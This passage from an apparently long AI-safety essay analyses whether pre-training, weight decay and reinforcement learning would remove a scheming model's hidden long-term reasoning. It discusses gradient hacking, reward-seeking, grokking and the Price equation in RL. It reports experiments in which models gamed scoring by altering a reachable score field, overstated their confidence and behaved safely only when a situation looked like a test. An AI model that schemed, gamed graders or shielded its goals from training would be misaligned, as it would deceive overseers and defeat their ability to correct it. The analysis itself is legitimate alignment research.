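The account also predicts that discarding some biographies could help, because the remaining ones would appear more often. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy was close to zero. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of them, without changing the total share of the text made up of biographies, accuracy rose to 37%. It was 40% when they kept 56%, but almost zero when they kept 62.5%.

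These results contradict the simplest version of linear accumulation, in which a long enough run makes up for a low share. Each time a biography appears, its gradient favors storing it. But storing it leaves less capacity for web text, so the gradients from web text oppose the change. Below the threshold, giving up web knowledge to store the biography would raise the loss on the whole mixture, and a longer run only accumulates more gradient against storing it. The slope g and loss gap δ must therefore reflect all the training text, including whatever competes for the same capacity.

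The capacity account describes the best possible model of a given size, which training may not reach, so it doesn't explain how training time grows near the threshold. The threshold also concerns patterns that take capacity to learn. If a change frees capacity, pressure from other text should help the model learn that change rather than hinder it.

### Slow removal of memorized answers

Small networks sometimes replace one solution with another long after they appear to have finished learning. In a typical experiment, a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. It soon gets every training example right but does poorly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rises abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

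*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to competition between two circuits, or groups of weights that perform a task together. One memorizes the training examples, and the other calculates the answer by a general method. Weight decay favours the general circuit because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. This circuit develops more slowly, but once it works, weight decay shifts the network towards it and shrinks the memorizing circuit.

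A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general one doesn't. The paper therefore predicts a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Near this size, networks settled between the two solutions, with 83% accuracy on new examples in one case. The paper also confirmed that a network could learn the general method and then return to memorizing if it continued training on a dataset that was too small.

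Here weight decay, a weak but steady force, removes a circuit that causes no errors on the training data. It could also act in a frontier run. At the settings of the largest K2-Horizon run, decay at the peak learning rate would shrink a weight to about 1% of its starting size over 450,000 steps if no gradients maintained it. But a circuit that still helps with some text keeps receiving gradients that rebuild it, so decay may not remove it completely.

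Later work found that weight decay is not necessary for the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2026) analysed a classifier with two input features, a strong one and a weak one that varied much less. Gradient descent without weight decay quickly used the strong feature to separate the training examples, but corrected its use of the weak one very slowly. If the weak feature has a thousandth of the variance, errors along it fade about a thousand times more slowly. The classifier gets new examples wrong until it has corrected enough of this error. The paper also surveys other accounts in which a network groks without explicit regularization when it moves from nearly fixed internal features to learning new ones.

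Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob then changed the optimizer so that each weight matrix's gradient had equal strength in every direction. On modular addition, networks trained this way generalized after a few epochs, while those trained with plain SGD went through a long plateau. Muon evens out its updates in a similar way, so a frontier run that uses it might avoid some of this delay.

The two explanations are compatible, since weight decay could determine which circuit survives while slow gradient directions determine how long the change takes. But these networks passed over small datasets many times, which made memorization effective. In pre-training, a model sees most text only once, so a memorizing circuit has much less opportunity to develop.

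## Would the push remove a scheming model's extra reasoning?

In the grokking experiments, networks dropped their memorized answers only after a better circuit had formed alongside them. For a schemer, the better circuit would be a direct motive to do the task, with no long-term goal behind it. The calculations so far depend on four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the loss falls steadily on the way from the scheming model to one with that motive, that the extra reasoning carries some penalty, that scheming has no advantages to offset the penalty, and that the push acts for the whole training run.

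### The case that gradient descent leaves no slack

Writers on AI safety sometimes discuss gradient hacking, in which part of a network protects itself by influencing training updates. There is a good argument that this is nearly impossible in pre-training. Suppose a circuit H makes another part of the network, X, give slightly worse predictions. Training computes the slope of the loss for every weight at once, so a single update adjusts every weight that contributes to the error. It disrupts H's internal workings, weakens H's inputs and its connection to X, and makes X less sensitive to H.

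Past usefulness doesn't protect H either, because each gradient depends only on the current weights and the current minibatch. A booby trap that made the loss jump after a larger change to H would also fail, because the gradient wouldn't reflect that jump. Gradient descent would set off the trap, and later updates would repair the damage.

The argument has an exception where the loss is very flat, because H could survive an entire training run there. A penalty of a millionth of a nat can easily produce such a region. Adam and Muon take larger steps in flat directions, which should remove H sooner, but as we have seen, even Adam may not do so before training ends. The argument also assumes that the model can't influence its training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which gives a schemer some control over the updates it receives.

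### Reasoning that the model relies on

A schemer's reasoning also differs from H in being the reason the model does its task. Suppose the model performs well only because it has concluded that good performance will bring it power. Weakening that conclusion by 1% saves 1% of the extra cost, or 0.00000001 nats. But if the model then makes 1% less effort, and effort is worth 0.01 nats in total, the loss rises by 0.0001 nats, which is 10,000 times the saving. The local gradient therefore pushes towards stronger scheming, even though the honest model has a lower loss.

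Training could get around this by building the direct motive first. Once that motive supports the model's performance, weakening the scheming no longer hurts performance. But the early stages could be very slow. Suppose the new motive depends on two weights, a and b, which work only in combination and lower the loss by δab. The slope is δb for a and δa for b. If both weights start at a thousandth of their full size, each slope starts at a thousandth of its eventual size. With the same noise from other text, the push needs a million times as many tokens to match the noise. For s = 0.1, that raises the requirement from 10 billion tokens to 10¹⁶, over 600 times the length of the largest K2-Horizon run. If both weights are exactly zero, both slopes are zero and there is no push.

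That example may be too pessimistic about real models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about which motives reinforcement learning favours, suggests that imitating humans could already have made the intended motives prominent in a model. A model that has learned to predict conscientious people already has much of what it needs to be conscientious, so the relevant weights may start far from zero.

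Large networks also have a huge number of directions to move in. Researchers have often managed to connect separately trained networks by curved paths along which the loss stays low, which makes it less likely that a schemer is trapped in a region surrounded by higher loss. But a path can count as low-loss and still have a bump that matters here. A bump of a thousandth of a nat would be easy to overlook, and it would be a thousand times as high as the loss gap. Even if we measured the loss of both finished models perfectly, we still wouldn't know which way the loss slopes around either one.

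### Does the extra reasoning raise the loss?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Reasoning that uses ten of those layers therefore doesn't delay the answer, and the loss doesn't penalize time or electricity. Extra reasoning raises the loss only if it displaces something useful. It might use weights or layers that another calculation needs, or take up room in the activations that carry information from one layer to the next.

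How much useful computation the extra reasoning displaces depends on how full the network is. On one view, gradient descent selects the best program that fits within fixed limits on steps and memory, so anything wasteful takes room from a better program. Planning and explicit search then seem to use more of those resources than they are worth. On another view, good solutions are plentiful and rarely reach those limits. The main pressure then comes from regularization such as weight decay, which penalizes the size of the weights rather than the time a calculation takes. The experiments with invented biographies showed that networks can run out of room for facts, but that is only indirect evidence about scheming, which might need little storage but several consecutive steps.

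Weight decay should shrink a circuit that checks whether the time has come to act, because the answer is always no during training and the check contributes nothing to the predictions. This could hold even if the check runs in a different part of the network each time. That might happen if the model has learned something like an interpreter, which runs small programs on whichever layers are free. No particular set of weights would then carry out the check, but storing the program and choosing where to run it would still take weights. Other tasks might preserve the interpreter, but they would give training no reason to preserve this program.

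The push against extra reasoning is more obvious when the model writes it out. Many models now think in text before they answer, and a developer may penalize length. Suppose a schemer writes 20 tokens per answer about its long-term plans, and the developer deducts 0.1 from the reward for every 10,000 tokens. The plans then lower the reward by 0.0002 per answer. A model that does the same thinking inside its layers avoids this penalty.

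### Remembering the conclusion

Carlsmith thought a schemer might store the conclusion that it should behave well. If so, the computation needed to reach that conclusion would be small when averaged over a very long training period. Critics object that a language model carries nothing from one training example to the next except changes to its weights. Defenders reply that these changes are enough, because if the reasoning helps the model predict the text, the update strengthens that reasoning and the model learns the conclusion.

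The critics also doubt that the reasoning would fit in a single pass. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't multiply numbers of unlimited length in one pass. It seems odd to expect it to derive a plan for seizing power while predicting the word "purple", when training on text rewards multiplication much more directly. The defenders answer that the plan takes fewer consecutive steps than multiplying two five-digit numbers, and that models already predict conversations in which one person deceives another. The objection seems strongest for pre-training and weaker for a model that writes out pages of reasoning, which has far more consecutive steps available.

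If a model stores the conclusion, the push against extra reasoning may have caused this. Training favours any change that lowers the loss, and a shortcut from "this is a task" to "do it well" could lower it nearly as much as giving up the goal would. The shortcut may also require a much smaller change to the weights.

The shortcut then shrinks the penalty. If it removes 95% of a penalty of a millionth of a nat, and s is still 0.1, the number of tokens at which the remaining push matches the noise rises 400-fold, from 10 billion to 4 trillion. Most of the penalty disappears fairly easily, but the model's goal doesn't change.

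As Carlsmith pointed out, checking for an opportunity is harder to replace with a stored answer. *The behavioral selection model* adds that a schemer that can't reliably tell a trap from a real opening may give itself away, and training or the developers would then remove it. That penalty would be large and visible, so the argument about faint signals would be unnecessary. The essay also describes how a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training might gradually turn into a model that wants reward for its own sake, because the parts that would make an exception never get used.

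Experiments with other unwanted habits show that a habit can spread without any visible loss of performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with small loopholes in their scoring. Models learned to appear safe only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate how sure they were of an answer, and to alter a score field they could reach. In some cases their ordinary scores held steady or improved while the habit became more common, and some habits became harder to remove once the model had learned them. However, training rewarded these habits, so we can't infer from them what happens to a habit that has only disadvantages.

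### Advantages accumulate too

Any steady difference in loss accumulates in the same way, whichever model it favours. If extra reasoning raises a schemer's loss by 1.0 millionths of a nat and a simpler goal lowers it by 1.2 millionths, the net push of 0.2 millionths is towards scheming. With s = 0.1, the largest K2-Horizon run would give that push a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8. Ten times as much data would raise it to 25. Longer training makes the outcome more certain, but it doesn't help us predict which model will be favoured.

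Carlsmith guessed that the share of computation a schemer wastes is a thousand times the share of parameters it saves. To compare these in nats, suppose that losing a fraction f of either one raises the loss by 0.08f. (This would hold for a model with a loss of about one nat if loss fell as size to the power −0.08.) If the extra reasoning uses 0.1% of the computation, it raises the loss by 80 millionths of a nat, while the simpler goal, which saves a millionth of the parameters, lowers it by 0.08 millionths. But if 99.9% of the extra reasoning uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle, it raises the loss by only 0.08 millionths, and the two effects cancel. So whether scheming raises or lowers the loss overall depends on how much of the network is idle, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

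*The behavioral selection model* sets two arguments for scheming, simplicity and counting, against the speed penalty. Of these two, only simplicity describes a push, because a simpler goal can free parameters for other uses, which lowers the loss at every step. The counting argument is that a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, while far fewer goals amount to wanting reward itself. That affects which kind of model training is likely to find, but it doesn't change the loss, so its influence need not grow with the length of the run.

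Flawed rewards could matter much more than speed or simplicity. Suppose cheating raises the chance of success by ten percentage points on 1% of tasks. A schemer that does whatever scores best would then average 0.001 more reward per task than a model that follows the developers' intentions, which is five times the length penalty in the earlier example.

A model that pursues reward for its own sake gains the same 0.001 without needing the long-term plan. Compared with this model, the schemer's extra reasoning is purely a disadvantage, at least if we ignore simplicity. The speed argument therefore better explains why training would favor reward-seekers over schemers than why it would favor honest models over schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously a wider family of similar motives, which carry different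 risks. Removing a schemer's extra reasoning could leave a model with any of these motives.

### When does the clock start?

Gradients can't push against reasoning that a model doesn't yet do, so if scheming appears late, only the remaining training can push against it. The table applies this to the largest K2-Horizon run, with a loss gap of a millionth of a nat. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which took place between mid-training and the final fine-tuning on demonstrations.

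| When scheming appears | Tokens left | Highest ratio if s = 0.1 | Highest ratio if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training phase 2 | 10.3 trillion | 32 | 4.0 |
| Start of mid-training | 2.2 trillion | 15 | 1.9 |
| During reinforcement learning | 0.33 trillion | 5.7 | 0.7 |

The true ratios would be lower because the learning rate fell over this period, but the push could still be detectable in most of these cases. The harder problem is how far the model has to move. Mid-training was equivalent to roughly 20,000 steps at the peak learning rate. In the earlier Adam example, reaching the efficient version took 57,000 steps, so mid-training would cover about a third of the distance.

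There is some evidence that the relevant kind of thinking appears late in training. Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a frontier training run during which a model started to reason about how a task would be graded, which he calls metagaming. In a simple test environment, reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities also made a model favour hints about the reward over direct instructions.

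*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. Attention to the grader grew during training, so any disadvantage it brought was too small to stop that growth, though this behavior isn't scheming in Carlsmith's sense.

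### How many answers would reinforcement learning need?

Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give one reward for an answer thousands of tokens long. Suppose half of a model's answers contain some extra reasoning, and answers are about equally likely to be correct, with a reward of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0. After N answers, the difference in average reward between the two halves has a standard error of about 1/√N. If the extra reasoning lowers the average reward by c, it therefore takes about 1/c² answers for the standard error to shrink to the size of that effect.

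| Cost in average reward | Answers needed to match the noise |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million |
| 0.0002 (the length charge above) | 25 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 trillion |

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) give full counts for a small run. They trained a half-billion-parameter model for 100 updates, each with 16 arithmetic questions and eight answers per question. The total of 12,800 answers is enough to detect a disadvantage of about 0.009. Developers of frontier models publish token counts for pre-training much more readily than answer counts for reinforcement learning, so it's hard to say where a large run would fall in the table.

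The training method also matters. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. This removes the noise caused by differences in question difficulty, so fewer answers may be enough. But a question contributes no push when every answer earns the same reward, so if a scheming model and an honest model both solve a task every time, training on that task won't favor either one.

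Many developers also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much a small reduction in reward can change its behaviour, however long the run lasts. If the penalty has strength β and a behaviour reduces reward by c, the optimal policy lowers the log-odds of that behaviour by c/β from its starting value. With c = 0.0002 and β = 0.0025, a habit that initially appears in half of all answers would fall to 48% and stay there.

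*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested this kind of limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by raising the reward for certain kinds of formatting and training for 400 steps. Formatting increased at first, then levelled off below what the c/β rule implies. The paper conjectures that the optimization contains a second, hidden restraint with the same effect as a larger β.

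Some changes do keep growing. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* examined 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that the main direction of change in the weights grew linearly throughout training. Keeping only that direction preserved over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. We would expect this from a steady push, but this is the strongest push in the run. The push from a penalty of 0.0002 could behave quite differently.

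### Costs that appear in every environment

A schemer's extra reasoning may take little compute in any one task but occur in nearly all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The decomposition predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

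A calculation shows why variety would have this effect. Suppose a run of T updates is split equally among 1,000 environments. A habit that gains 0.1 of reward in one environment, and is useless elsewhere, accumulates 0.1 × T/1,000, or 0.0001T. A strategy that gains only 0.001, but in every environment, accumulates 0.001T, which is ten times as much, provided that learning it in one environment strengthens it in all the others.

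Consistent disadvantages accumulate in the same way. Extra reasoning with a disadvantage of 0.001 in every environment accumulates a push of −0.001T, so varied training should be good at removing small, universal inefficiencies that narrow training would leave in place. But the advantages of scheming may be just as universal. If planning for reward has an advantage of 0.002 in every environment and the long-term goal behind it has a disadvantage of 0.001, the combination still accumulates a push of +0.001T, and adding environments doesn't change that. Variety helps remove the long-term goal only where training can separate it from the planning. Training would then favour a model that plans for reward without that goal.

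*Physics of RL*, a blog post with an earlier toy model of the same idea, shows how the outcome depends on the starting point. The model can solve each task with or without thinking about reward, and both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more the model uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Under the post's assumptions, reward-seeking can start very rare and still win if there are enough environments. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

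The toy model leaves out speed penalties, such as a penalty for long reasoning. One commenter argued that it needs one. If reward-seeking only adds to the skills each task requires anyway, the commenter wrote, it isn't worth the penalty, and training should develop the skills instead. A penalty would matter most late in the run, when both approaches earn nearly full reward and little else distinguishes them. But by then, one approach may have nearly disappeared. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic calls this a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happened to try first.

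Soubki and colleagues make the role of variation precise. They show that the change in how common a trait is, from one update to the next, follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of ωΔs

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer (unrelated to the spread s used earlier), and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive when the update tends to raise the probability of answers that have more of the trait. The second term covers changes in how much of the trait the same answer has, which can happen when the trait is a pattern inside the network.

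In one experiment, arithmetic questions included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. They learned to follow suggestions because doing so correlated with reward. In a simpler simulation, traits that correlated with low reward became rarer, and a trait that appeared in none of the answers could not change at all.

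If every answer contains the extra reasoning, the covariance is zero, and selection among answers can't reduce the reasoning, however large the penalty c for it is. If a fraction p of answers contain it, the change per update is roughly proportional to c × p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 99% than at p = 50%. This kind of selection would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the extra reasoning of a schemer that reasons about its long-term goal in every answer.

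That leaves the second term as the only one that could reduce extra reasoning shared by every answer. An update that makes correct answers more probable can also change the calculations that produce them, much as in pre-training, and wasteful calculations could shrink. Soubki and colleagues deliberately excluded this effect when they tracked patterns inside a model, by training only the layers above the one they measured. Whether the wasteful calculations would shrink depends, again, on which way the loss slopes at the model's current parameters.
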